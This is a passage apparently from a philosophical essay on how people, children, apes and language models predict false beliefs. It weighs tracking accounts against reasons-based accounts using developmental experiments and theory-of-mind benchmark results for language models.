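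Stich and Nichols later came closer to Heal's view. In 1997, they described a possible hybrid account, on which people use simulation to predict others' inferences and a theory to predict their decisions. In their book *Mindreading* (2003), they accepted that people predict others' inferences by using their own reasoning, because people predict inferences so well that it would be surprising if they relied on a separate theory of reasoning. Stich and Nichols still thought that people use a theory to predict desires.

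The lottery experiment gives this division some support. The same observers who mispredicted the prices also predicted which sentences the man on the tape would consider grammatical, and 84% of these predictions matched the experimenters' own view of the sentences. They could do this by reading each sentence and asking whether it sounded right to them, as Harris had suggested.

The concession fits young children less well. In 1992, Stich and Nichols had argued against simulation by citing the finding that young children overlook other people's inferences, even when the children can make the same inferences themselves. Children who used their own reasoning to predict other people's shouldn't make this mistake. The two claims are compatible if people start simulating inferences only later, or if questions about what someone else *knows* confused the children.

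### Reasons and the causal history of reasons

Helen's prediction about Frank seems to involve both a reason and something that isn't one. In his work on everyday explanations, Malle distinguishes a person's reasons from the causal history of those reasons. Her reasons are the considerations she bases her decision to act on. Their causal history is whatever led her to have them, such as her upbringing, character or mood, whether or not she considers it. For example, a woman's reason for staying at home on election day may be that she thinks her vote won't matter. The causal history of that reason may include growing up in a family that never discussed politics.

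Malle drew this distinction for actions, but it can be extended to beliefs. Frank's reason for thinking the publisher is interested is its silence. His longing to see the book in print is part of the belief's causal history, because it explains why he takes silence as a good sign. He would readily cite the silence, but not the longing. If he came to think he was hopeful only because he wanted the book to come out, he would probably become less hopeful.

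This suggests a weaker thesis than the reasons-based account, namely that predicting a false belief requires modelling how it came about, but the model needn't provide any justification for it. Helen meets this condition in all four of her predictions, since she knows about her brother's hopes, his old routine, his trouble with names and his manager's prejudice. So does the teacher who knows her pupil's faulty method of subtraction.

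Suppose Helen's neighbour has noticed only that Frank takes any silence to mean yes. She and Helen make the same prediction about the novel. Then a better publisher offers to take the book, and Frank starts hoping that the original one will turn him down and save him an awkward letter. The neighbour still expects him to think the original publisher will say yes, while Helen expects him to start reading its silence as a no. Helen does better because she knows that Frank's hopes were producing his belief.

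Helen needs to know about Frank's reasons as well as his wishes. If the original publisher sends a clear rejection, Frank will believe it, however much he once wanted an acceptance. His wishes affect how he interprets ambiguous evidence, so Helen has to keep track of that evidence to know how much they can sway his belief. Even predicting wishful thinking usually requires some model of the person's reasons, though the reasons need not be good.

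Frank's belief about the Tuesday meeting is different, because habit seems to produce it without giving him a reason. Helen can predict it if she knows that people go on expecting what they are used to. This is a regularity about what causes beliefs, and someone who applies it is tracking, so the weaker thesis no longer excludes all tracking. The last-seen rule also concerns how a belief arose, so it may satisfy the thesis too.

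Even the weaker thesis is false as a strict requirement. Suppose Frank always hums when he expects good news. Someone who hears him humming can infer this belief and predict that he will buy champagne, without knowing why he holds it. But the humming is an effect of the belief, so it can't help anyone predict beforehand what he will make of the publisher's silence. The thesis is more plausible if we limit it to predictions made before the belief forms, especially in situations unlike any the predictor has seen.

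People's mistakes about themselves fit this version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people mispredict their own behaviour in exactly the circumstances where they give contrived explanations of it. We would expect this if predicting and explaining behaviour both depend on knowing what produces it. But people may predict familiar cases correctly from experience alone, so the finding doesn't show that their correct predictions come from that knowledge.

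### What is left of charity and humanity

Beliefs held for bad reasons count strongly against using the principle of charity to predict individual beliefs. If Helen assumed Frank would believe what his evidence supports, she would expect him to have given up on the publisher weeks ago. She can still use this assumption to predict most of his other beliefs, such as his belief that he wrote a novel or that the telephone hasn't rung. Davidson's argument requires only that the assumption hold for most beliefs, but that doesn't help her decide which of Frank's beliefs will be the exceptions.

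The principle of humanity does better, but its prediction depends on what counts as Frank's circumstances. If they include only his evidence and his hopes, the prediction is wrong, because Helen is a pessimist and would have expected a rejection in his place. If they also include his optimism, the prediction is right, but only because Helen already knows how optimism affects what he believes, which she could not have learned by consulting her own reactions.

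In Loewenstein and Adler's mug study, students mispredicted even their own reactions, only minutes in advance. This is a further difficulty for using the principle of humanity to make predictions, because the predictions are only as good as the interpreter's knowledge of how she would really react. For bias and attachment, she may have to get that knowledge by watching what people do. The principle could still be correct as a standard for which beliefs and desires to ascribe.

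## Asking why instead of what next: explanation tests in children and apes

Helen and her neighbour both predict that Frank will take the publisher's silence as good news, but only Helen knows why. Asking each of them for an explanation would reveal this difference sooner than waiting for Frank's situation to change and seeing whose predictions hold up. Andrews thinks that psychologists studying children and apes should also look for explanations, because correct predictions don't show that someone is thinking about another's mind.

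### Predictions and surprises

Povinelli and Vonk claim that chimpanzees could pass prediction tests by using regularities in behaviour, and Andrews points out that the same applies to children. A child can pass the Maxi task with the rule that people look for things where they left them, which she could have learned just from her own searches. Andrews argues that researchers should hold children and chimpanzees to the same standard, and that prediction tests alone won't settle whether either understands minds.

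Van Leeuwen (2013), reviewing Andrews's later book *Do Apes Read Minds?*, objects that the rule doesn't cover false belief tasks in which the mistaken person never leaves the object anywhere, but watches an experimenter's hand move it. He thinks only belief ascription concisely explains success across so many different tasks. A rule about where people last saw things would cover his example, but his objection has some force if each new task needs another rule.

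The same uncertainty affects the best evidence that apes anticipate mistaken actions. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) describes films in which a man sees a stone hidden in one of two boxes and leaves, and the stone is gone when he returns. Of the 22 apes that looked at either box before he reached for one, 17 looked first at the box where he had last seen the stone. When the researchers replaced the man with a green semicircle, 14 of 22 apes looked first at the corresponding box, which could easily happen by chance. But 14 is not far below 17, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the man made a difference. Krupenye and colleagues also leave open whether the apes took his perspective or followed a rule about behaviour.

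Povinelli and Vonk hoped to avoid this problem with their bucket test, in which a chimpanzee tries on an opaque bucket and a see-through one, then begs from one of two people wearing them. Andrews replies that the chimpanzee might just learn that it can't do much in the opaque bucket, and so beg from the person who can do things. She compares this to eating a poisonous berry alone, getting sick, and expecting the berry to make others sick too, which is reasoning from oneself to others without thinking about minds. Vonk answered that the opaque bucket doesn't restrict a chimpanzee's movements. In that case, Andrews says, even a chimpanzee that understood seeing would have no reason to think the wearer couldn't hand over food.

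This last step seems hasty. A person wearing an opaque bucket may be able to hand over food but unable to see anyone begging for it, and a chimpanzee that understood seeing might realise this. Povinelli and Vonk's test may therefore be more informative than Andrews allows, although a chimpanzee could still pass it in the way she describes.

### The switched bucket

Andrews proposes giving chimpanzees something to explain. We usually want an explanation when someone does something we didn't expect, and the regularity behind our expectation can't explain what they did. In her version of the bucket test, a chimpanzee first learns that it can see while wearing a bucket with a see-through visor. The experimenter then secretly swaps this bucket for one that looks identical but is opaque. When another chimpanzee puts it on and starts behaving strangely, the first may wonder whether its companion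 can see, and examine the bucket.

Andrews admits that no single response would count as passing. She also reports that two of her students objected that the chimpanzee may examine the bucket to find out what is physically wrong with it, without thinking about what its companion can see. She accepts this but replies that no one experiment could establish that chimpanzees understand minds, and that a positive result would only strengthen the case alongside other evidence.

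A system that uses only behavioural regularities could also respond to a surprise by looking for a cue it had missed. If a chimpanzee has noticed that others stumble when something covers their faces, it might check the bucket for a covering. Even if the chimpanzee passed convincingly, this would show only that it understood that its companion couldn't see. It could understand this lack of access without ascribing a false belief to its companion or finding reasons for one.

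In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), Andrews writes that, to her knowledge, nobody had yet studied whether chimpanzees seek explanations of each other's behaviour. She suggests letting one chimpanzee find another screaming at what appears to be a banana, with a snake hidden behind a barrier. If the newcomer looked puzzled, explored and then seemed satisfied, it might have been seeking an explanation. But seeing a snake is more likely to terrify a chimpanzee than to satisfy it. The primatologist Frans de Waal told Andrews that chimpanzees do run towards screaming companions to see what is wrong. She thinks they may only be gathering information, and that a chimpanzee seeking an explanation would also look puzzled.

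She also suggests having a chimpanzee compete for food with one that is addicted to morphine and ignores the food. She leaves this as a thought experiment because it would be wrong to addict a chimpanzee. In a blog post, *Explaining without language*, she says she is struggling to devise a test that would confirm mindreading in chimpanzees. In the snake test, for example, the newcomer could explain its companion's fear just by the presence of a snake. None of her scenarios requires the chimpanzee to explain behaviour by a false belief.

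### Children's explanations

Researchers can ask children who can talk for an explanation. In the studies Andrews reviews, two-year-olds already explain what people do, but mostly by citing feelings, wants or the situation. One child aged two and a half said she took off her socks because it wasn't cold outside. Most studies find that children don't explain actions by citing beliefs until about age four.

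In 1989, Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman reported that children can explain a mistaken action well before they can predict one. *Theory of Mind and Self-Control* (Perner, Lang and Kloo, 2002) describes the experiment and the dispute that followed. Bartsch and Wellman showed children an empty plaster box and told them that a puppet called Bill had cut himself and wanted a plaster. Bill looked in the box, and the experimenters asked why he was looking there. If a child gave no good answer, they asked, "What does Bill think?"

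Without this prompt, only about as many children explained Bill's search as correctly predicted a search in the standard task. The apparent advantage of explanation came entirely from children who mentioned plasters after the prompt. Some of them may have thought the question was about what Bill wanted, and with the box empty, they had nothing else to mention. When Louis Moses and John Flavell put rocks in the box in 1990, the advantage disappeared. They also found that many younger children gave the same answer about what the character was thinking even after he had discovered the rocks. In 1998, Heinz Wimmer and Heinz Mayringer found that it was as hard for children to answer open questions about a mistaken action as to predict one.

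Elizabeth Robinson and Peter Mitchell tried to make explaining easier by offering children a choice. In their 1995 story, identical twins put a ball in a box, and one leaves. The other plays with the ball some more, puts it in a second box and leaves too. When both come back, one goes to each box. The experimenters asked whether the twin who went to the original box did so because he had left early or because he had played with the ball some more. In one experiment, 67% of children chose correctly, but 15% made a correct prediction. In another, the figures were 87% and 45%.

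Guessing would produce some of this difference. A child who doesn't understand the story has an even chance of choosing the right explanation, but will usually predict that the twin will go to where the ball is. If a fraction $k$ of children understand and the rest guess, the share of correct explanations should be

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

With $k = 0.15$, this gives 57.5%. Perner and colleagues conclude that guessing accounts for almost all of the difference, and estimate from the observed 67% that 24.5% understood. But they get this estimate by assuming that 85% were guessing, and the two figures add up to more than 100%. Solving the equation gives $k = 0.34$ for 67% and $k = 0.74$ for 87%. On these figures, explaining still looks considerably easier than predicting after correcting for guesses.

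Perner and colleagues' first experiment provides more direct evidence that it isn't. They told 56 children aged three to six three versions of the twin story and asked about the mistaken twin, "Why does this one look in this box?" Whatever the child answered, they then offered the two explanations to choose from. The same children also made two predictions, one in another twin story and one in a traditional false belief task. Of the 17 children who got both predictions wrong, eight chose the right explanation more often than the wrong one and six did the reverse, which is about what guessing would produce.

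The experimenters also gave the children a card-sorting task, which measures a kind of self-control. After sorting cards by colour, the children had to sort them by size or shape, and younger children often kept sorting by colour. Children who did well on this task were already known to do better on false belief tasks. A popular explanation was that a child predicting where Maxi will look has to resist naming the chocolate's real location. If so, self-control should matter less when the story already shows where he looks and the child only has to say why.

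In a second experiment, 73 children aged two to five made two predictions and gave two explanations, all in traditional stories. The table shows the results. The correlations in brackets allow for age, vocabulary and memory of the story.

| | 56 children | 73 children |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 59% | 61% |
| Correct answers to "why" | 45% | 32% |
| Predictions and card sorting | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.39 (0.14) |
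| Answers to "why" and card sorting | 0.57 (0.29) | 0.60 (0.42) |
| Chosen explanations and card sorting | 0.65 (0.47) | not tested |

Children's explanations were about as closely related to card sorting as their predictions were, and more closely in the second experiment. Having to resist answering with the real location therefore can't be the whole reason why prediction is hard. Children might also have been tempted to mention the ball when explaining, and over half of the wrong answers to "why" did refer to what the twin wanted or to where the ball really was. But children who failed the predictions didn't consistently choose the explanation that mentioned playing with the ball.

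The two experiments also provide evidence on whether children who can predict a mistake can explain it. Predictions and answers to "why" correlated at 0.58 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. After allowing for age, vocabulary and memory of the story, these correlations fell to 0.22 and 0.08, neither statistically significant. In the first experiment, though, predictions and *chosen* explanations still correlated at 0.37. With only two or three questions of each kind, the scores are too rough to rule out a closer connection. But in the second experiment, 15 of the 38 children who got both predictions right gave no acceptable explanation. These children could have predicted by tracking, or they could have understood the mistake but been unable to put it into words.

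### Explaining the search and explaining the belief

If someone asks why Maxi looked in the red cupboard, a good answer has to mention his belief, as in "because he thought the chocolate was there." If they then ask why he thought so, a good answer has to say how he came to believe it, for example that he put the chocolate there and didn't see his mother move it.

Someone can explain a mistaken search by citing a false belief without knowing where the belief came from. The children who were simply told of a puppet's false belief about a coin could have explained why it reached for the wrong box, but not why it held the belief. Defenders of tracking who accept that people ascribe beliefs can therefore expect children to cite beliefs when explaining actions. The reasons-based account also includes a claim about the grounds for the belief, and researchers can test that claim only by asking about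 those grounds.

None of these studies asked children why the mistaken character believed what he did. Bartsch and Wellman asked why Bill was looking in the box and then what he thought. Wimmer and Mayringer also asked children to explain mistaken actions, and Moses and Flavell asked what the character was thinking. Kuhn and Pearsall came closer by asking children how they knew who had won a race, but that question was about the children's own beliefs.

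Perner and colleagues asked why the twin was looking in the box, but they also accepted answers about how he came to believe the ball was there. They put "He thought it was in there" in the same category as "he didn't see it being moved", although the first states his belief and the second is about what he saw. This category contained 44 answers. Another 32 gave relevant facts from the story, such as that he had been away or that the ball had been in the box earlier. All 76 counted as correct. The 32 answers that gave story facts all mentioned something that could explain the belief, but how many of the other 44 did so can't be determined from the published categories.

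In Robinson and Mitchell's twin story, the correct choice did mention a cause of the mistake, the twin's early departure. But a child could choose it by associating absence with going to the wrong box, without working out what the twin believed or why. Perner and colleagues doubt that many children did this. Their own results suggest that children who couldn't predict the search mostly guessed, which also counts against the association being common.

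Children's answers can be hard to classify even when experimenters record them exactly. A child may say that a boy is looking for his teddy behind the couch "because that's where he left it". Malle's method would treat this as a reference to the boy's belief with the words "he thinks" left out. Andrews objects that very young children give such answers before they show any understanding of belief. She suggests that the child may be explaining what the boy should do given his past experience. The answer does mention something that gives the boy a reason to think the teddy is there, but a child who had only learned that people search where they leave things could say the same.

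Andrews's argument faces this difficulty too. A three-year-old who expects Maxi to go to the green cupboard may be surprised when he goes to the red one. But "he left it there" removes the surprise by appealing to a different regularity, so a child can explain an unexpected action in terms of behaviour alone.

Children sometimes can't explain their own mistaken actions. In a 2004 experiment by Cristina Atance and Daniela O'Neill, which Andrews describes, three-year-olds saw a crayon box and said what was in it. The experimenter suggested that they fetch some paper to draw on, and then showed them that the box contained candles. Half of the children couldn't say what they had thought was inside, and 81% of these couldn't explain why they had fetched the paper. Even on trials where children remembered their belief, they failed to give a plausible explanation 35% of the time. Each child had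 recently held the belief and acted on it, so this failure can't be due only to the difficulty of working out someone else's view. But the experimenters asked the children why they had fetched the paper, so the results don't show whether the children knew that the box's appearance had misled them.

### Learned phrases and unspoken reasons

One objection to explanation tests is that children may pass by repeating a phrase. Adults often say things like "because she didn't see", and a child could learn to say this about someone who looks in the wrong place. (The same worry applies to language models, which have learned from far more explanations than any child has heard.) In Perner and colleagues' first experiment, 20 children gave acceptable answers in all three twin stories and 25 gave none. That consistency shows that the successful children weren't answering at random. But the mistaken twin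 had missed the move in every story, so a child with one suitable phrase could have succeeded each time.

Detecting a learned phrase requires stories in which the phrase is true but doesn't explain the belief. For example, in two stories Ines doesn't see her father move the sledge. In one, she thinks it is in the garage because her grandmother told her so. In the other, she thinks it is in the shed because of a track in the snow. "She didn't see" explains why she doesn't know where the sledge is, but not why she thinks it is in the garage rather than the shed, or the reverse. A child who understands her reasons should mention the grandmother in the first story and the track in the second.

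A child might have learned phrases for testimony and tracks too, so the experimenter could add a detail that changes which answer is good. If Ines saw the track but thought Tom had faked it, and went to the shed because a neighbour had seen the sledge there, "because of the track" is a bad explanation. A child who cites the neighbour has at least distinguished what Ines saw from what convinced her. A few learned phrases wouldn't be enough for a child to succeed on many unfamiliar stories of this kind.

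Children can also grasp a reason without being able to state it. In the first experiment by Perner and colleagues, children gave 92 wrong or uninformative answers to the question "why". When the experimenters then offered them a choice, they chose correctly 52 times, chose wrongly 28 times, and gave no answer 12 times. Guessing can account for many of the correct choices, but guessing alone would have produced only about 40 correct choices out of 80, so some children probably understood more than they could say.

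Andrews argues that explaining doesn't require speech. On her account, it typically begins when someone is puzzled and explores until they reach a belief that resolves the puzzlement. A person who works out that tapping a puzzle box opens it has an explanation before putting it into words. She also imagines a group of early humans without language whose scout has directed them to the wrong place to hunt. He leads them back to the landmark where he took a wrong turn and gestures that they should have gone another way. If this is possible, he has shown them how his mistake arose without saying anything about his beliefs.

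Replying to the post, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki accepts that animals without language may seek explanations, but doubts that these concern beliefs. He suggests that an animal may only be wondering which familiar pattern of behaviour it is seeing. In the scout example, the others may likewise learn which way to go at the landmark, and even that he went wrong there, without thinking about what he believed or why he believed it.

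Asking a child to correct someone's mistake instead of explaining it could make the test more specific. Suppose Ines wrongly thinks her sledge is in the shed, either because she read an old snow forecast in a newspaper or because she saw a track that Tom faked with a second sledge. The child can show her the date on the newspaper or the second sledge, neither of which reveals where her own sledge is. The child should show her the date if she has seen only the newspaper, and the second sledge if she has seen only the track. A child who reliably did this would be responding to the origin of the belief, even if the child couldn't say why Ines held it.

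## What language models' predictions of false beliefs show

A researcher can test a language model on hundreds of false belief stories and change one detail at a time, which is hard to do with a four-year-old. But the results help decide between a tracking account and a reasons-based one only if the two lead to different answers. They lead to the same answer in Maxi's story, so a model could get a perfect score on such stories either by reasoning about the character's evidence or by tracking.

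### Small changes to familiar stories

Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 specially written false belief tasks. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), he found that GPT models did about as well as young children. He argued that this ability had emerged as the models learned to predict text. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could make a GPT model fail. In one changed story, a transparent container has the wrong label, but anyone who finds it can see what is inside. Someone who understood why a wrong label usually misleads people would realise that this one would not.

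These failures suggest that the model relied on the label or the familiar plot. Passing an altered story is weaker support for the claim that a model represents a person's evidence, because a tracker could also pass with only one more rule, such as that people believe what they see over what they read.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, because newer models might have seen his in training. They tested four reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before answering, and also tested one of them, Claude, with this feature off. An answer earned full marks only if the reasoning given for it was also right, and half marks if the reasoning was nearly right or the model later corrected itself. The table gives the average score on the two questions about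 each story. All four models had perfect scores on ordinary first-order false belief stories, as did Claude with the feature off.

| Story | Claude | GPT-5 | Grok 3 mini | DeepSeek R1 | Claude, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box, wrong label | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Road sign he can't read | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Friend warns him about the label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
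| Wrong label he wrote himself | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flower moved from clear bag to aquarium | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower moved from top of chest to top of suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call about the move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the two flower stories, Adu leaves a flower in a room, and Lin moves it while Adu is out. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain sight, so he should know where it is. Nearly every answer was wrong. In its written reasoning, Claude classified the chest story as a classic false belief task and predicted that Adu would look where he had left the flower, which is also what the last-seen rule predicts.

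De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. But the models mostly did well on the see-through box story, which is just as visual. The wording may matter more, because it is stated in the box story that one can see what is inside, while readers of the flower stories have to infer that Adu can see the flower. The flower stories also include a statement that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a model could reasonably treat as a hint that he is mistaken. With only one story of each kind, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

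The road sign scenario comes closest to separating evidence from access. Jake is driving to Leiden and sees a sign that points left to Leiden, but he can't read. He has the same access to the sign as any other driver, but it gives him no reason to turn left. All five models got full marks on whether he is relieved to see the sign. GPT-5 got no marks on which way he will turn, but that question has no obvious right answer because he has to turn somewhere. A tracker could also pass by using the rule that people learn nothing from signs they can't read.

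Another story tests whether a model can tell good evidence from bad. Jake packs toys into a box and labels it "shoes" himself. With reasoning switched off, Claude predicted that Jake would believe the label over his own memory. It changed its answer when asked why. The story includes both the label and the memory, so Claude's mistake was about which of them should convince him.

### Who saw the object move

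It takes many stories to show how reliably a model uses even one cue. Trott and colleagues tested a single cue, whether John sees someone move his book, using 12 stories in 16 versions each. Every version mentions both the old and new places twice, in varying order, so a model that always names the place mentioned last gets half of them right. Of 613 people who completed one passage each, about 83% were right. The best of the 41 models reached 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%. Only 14 models reliably changed their preferences according to whether John had seen the move.

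Larger models tended to do better. Models with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored about eight percentage points higher on average. But the best performers were about half the size of the largest models.

These passages test only whether a model takes account of what John had access to. A system that followed one rule about whether he was present would score 100%. Even the best models scored lower, so they didn't track his access reliably, and a perfect score wouldn't have shown that they represented his evidence.

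For every model, Trott and colleagues could predict people's answers better from the model's preferences and whether John had been present than from the model's preferences alone. People therefore seem to use something beyond the regularities these models learned from text when they predict what someone believes. But all the models were small or mid-sized, and the larger ones matched people's answers more closely, so still larger models might account for more of people's answers.

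Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 models and separated the cases where John is mistaken from those where he is right. Larger models did better when John had missed the move but worse when he had watched it. Using "John thinks the book is in the" instead of a sentence about what John does made correct answers more likely when he was mistaken and less likely when he was right. Training models to follow instructions reduced this effect, but further training in reasoning strengthened it.

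Kouwenhoven and colleagues' explanation is that speakers who know something is true usually say that John *knows* it, and say that he *thinks* it when it may be false. A model can learn from this that "thinks" signals a mistake. The word isn't part of John's evidence, so a predictor that used only his evidence would ignore it. These models must therefore have relied partly on a cue in the question. But Trott and colleagues found that the wording influences people about as strongly as it does models, and people also consider what John saw. As Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge, a model that relies on the cue could also be reasoning about John.

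A high score on false beliefs alone can therefore be misleading. Let $A_F$ be a model's accuracy when the character is mistaken and $A_T$ its accuracy when he is right. If each wrong answer about a true belief treats him as mistaken, then

$$D = A_F - (1 - A_T) = A_F + A_T - 1$$

measures how much more often the model treats him as mistaken when he really is. A model that treats everyone as mistaken has perfect accuracy on false beliefs and a $D$ of zero. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded collection of stories about moved objects, from which one can calculate $D$:

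| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 0.19 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 0.28 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 0.28 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 0.36 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 0.46 |

With a longer chain of thought, o3-mini became almost perfect at predicting false beliefs. But it got no better at distinguishing mistaken people from correct ones, because it now predicted that most people were mistaken. Longer reasoning did help o1.

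Some children between four and six also pass false belief tasks and fail true belief ones, and the explanations proposed for this could apply to models. A model might follow a rule that people who cannot perceive something are wrong about it, or it might treat the question as a sign that someone has made a mistake. The effect of "thinks" fits the second explanation better, since that word changes the question but not what anyone can see.

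Other failures may have nothing to do with beliefs, because a model that loses track of the book can't predict where John thinks it is. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* checks for this by adding questions to the same passages. These cover where the object really is, who put it there, and where the character who moved it thinks it is. A model has to follow the story to answer them, but none of them involves a false belief.

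*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a separate tool converts the story into a formal description and records each change. Using the tool substantially raised models' scores on harder benchmarks. Low scores on long, complicated stories are therefore poor evidence that a model can't work out beliefs. A model that scores well, meanwhile, may have done little more than keep a good record of events and apply the last-seen rule to it.

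### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, none of which mentions what anyone sees or thinks. In one, the crisps in a can have gone mouldy, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, and whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. It is then told that she paid and has to answer whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

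| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A tracking account can easily explain this pattern. If a model has learned separately that shoppers don't know what is inside sealed packets and that people report mouldy food, it will get the first question right and the second wrong. A predictor that works from Mary's reasons should answer the two questions consistently, because she has no reason to report mould she doesn't know about.

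The judgment question most directly calls for a rationalizing explanation. Paying is reasonable from Mary's point of view, but the facts give her a reason not to. A model that calls paying unreasonable has answered from the facts alone, as a child using pure teleology would. But the question is ambiguous, because one could sensibly say that buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea whatever Mary thinks.

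The awareness scores may also overstate the models' ability. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, scored 91.8% on awareness and only 22.1% on behaviour, while a model three times its size scored 62.1% on awareness. A tendency to answer "no" seems a likelier explanation than a better grasp of what shoppers can see. The same tendency would lower a model's judgment score, because the correct judgment is always that the action was reasonable.

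A result in *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which tests 22 models on 46 kinds of task, supports this doubt. GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on a task about working out what someone knows from what she has perceived, compared with 96% on a task about hidden emotions, even though children master the hidden-emotions task later. But this test required an immediate answer, so GPT-5.1 could not reason in writing first.

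Even so, bias can't explain all the results in *SimpleToM*. When the researchers included a model's own answer about awareness in the next prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. The model could evidently use the fact that Mary was unaware, but often didn't without this reminder. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, raising its judgment score only to 42.2%.

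Asking the models to think step by step was generally less effective. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about how to stay safe from the snake and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. Its reasoning covered what someone who knew about the snake would have reason to do, but not whether the neighbour knew about it.

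A defender of the reasons-based account can fairly reply that classifying Mary as unaware isn't the same as ascribing a belief to her. But then the high awareness scores are irrelevant to the dispute, and only the mediocre behaviour scores remain. On the practical reading of "requires", these scores show that a predictor can do well on questions about access and still get about a third of people's actions wrong. They don't show that modelling Mary's evidence is the only remedy, since a tracker that consistently applied the rule "people who don't know about a problem carry on as normal" would do well on every behaviour question.

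### Comparing false beliefs of different origins

Nearly all these scores come from stories in which someone misses an event. In the stories about Ines's sledge, the last-seen rule failed when she had heard a false report, drawn a conclusion or found a planted track. A model that relied on that rule should score lower on those kinds of stories.

De Haan and colleagues' stories include testimony, and every model did far better on the phone call than on the flowers in plain sight. But the testimony is true. Lin tells Adu that he is going to move the flower and then does so, and the friend who warns Jake about the label is also right, so a model could answer correctly by saying where things really are. A test of whether a model can predict a belief from testimony needs a speaker who is wrong, as Ines's grandmother was about the garage.

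Tests of deception may not fill the gap. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how a model does on standard false belief tasks and on tasks where people hide something for personal gain and the model must predict what the deceived person will do. But a person who has a fact hidden from him is in much the same position as Maxi, because neither sees what happened, whereas a lie or a planted clue would give him something new to believe.

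*SimpleToM* compares more situations, using ten types of story that differ in why the person is unaware. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B made better judgments, though still poor ones, on stories about reused containers with misleading labels and about bags and other personal containers than on other types. Models also predicted behaviour unusually well in stories about health products. The researchers suggest that the container stories resemble the well-known Smarties task, and that safety training makes models more careful about health. If they are right, the differences depend more on how familiar or sensitive the subject is than on how the belief arose.

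Tong and colleagues come closer to testing inference. One of their tasks concerns false beliefs that arise when an event breaks an expected sequence. Average accuracy was about 15% lower on this task than on first-order false belief tasks. In another task, based on the story of the blind men and the elephant, the model has to recognise that someone who relies on a single sense can misjudge an object. Average accuracy was only about 50%, with four answer options. Both results would be expected if models are better at recording missed events than at following what someone concludes from partial evidence. But the averages cover models released between 2023 and 2025, and the tasks also differ in subject, length and wording.

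A model might also be able to identify the origin of a belief without using that origin to make a prediction. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) gave models 895 stories with lists of the characters' beliefs and asked them to label each belief in several ways, including by its source, such as perception, memory, testimony or inference. Accuracy on the source label ranged from 55% for Llama-3.1-8B to 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 83%. The models did worse at identifying whether information was private, shared or public, and none exceeded 75%.

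The reference labels came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had agreed with human labels 94% of the time on a small trial set. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event she had missed, so its correct answers can't have depended on an accurate record of who knew what.

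*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to produce beliefs in others, not just predict them. On its false belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher than people's, while Claude Opus 4.1's was about 18 points lower. However, a planner can create a false belief just by moving something while the other person is away. A task would have to exclude this method to show that the planner had worked out what someone would conclude from a clue.

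None of these studies compares one model's predictions across matched stories that differ only in the origin of the false belief, and there may not yet be one that does. The sledge stories suggest how to run it. The sledge would always be in the cellar, and Ines would think it was somewhere else because she had missed the move, heard an honest mistake, believed a lie, drawn an inference or seen a planted track. The number of stories matters too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% accuracy at the usual 5% level of significance, a researcher would need, for each origin, about

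$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} \approx 196$$

independent stories. Fewer might be enough if each story appeared in all five versions. It would also be best to test current models, since GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in these studies, already has several successors.

A lower score on inferred beliefs could also reflect training data, because models have probably read far more stories about missed events than about misleading tracks. A more informative test would add a detail that changes what Ines has reason to think, such as undisturbed snow against the shed door. A model that represents her evidence should stop predicting the shed when she can see the snow, but keep predicting it when the snow is hidden from her window. A tracker that only associates undisturbed snow with fake tracks would change its prediction in both cases.

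## Tests that ask a language model why someone is mistaken

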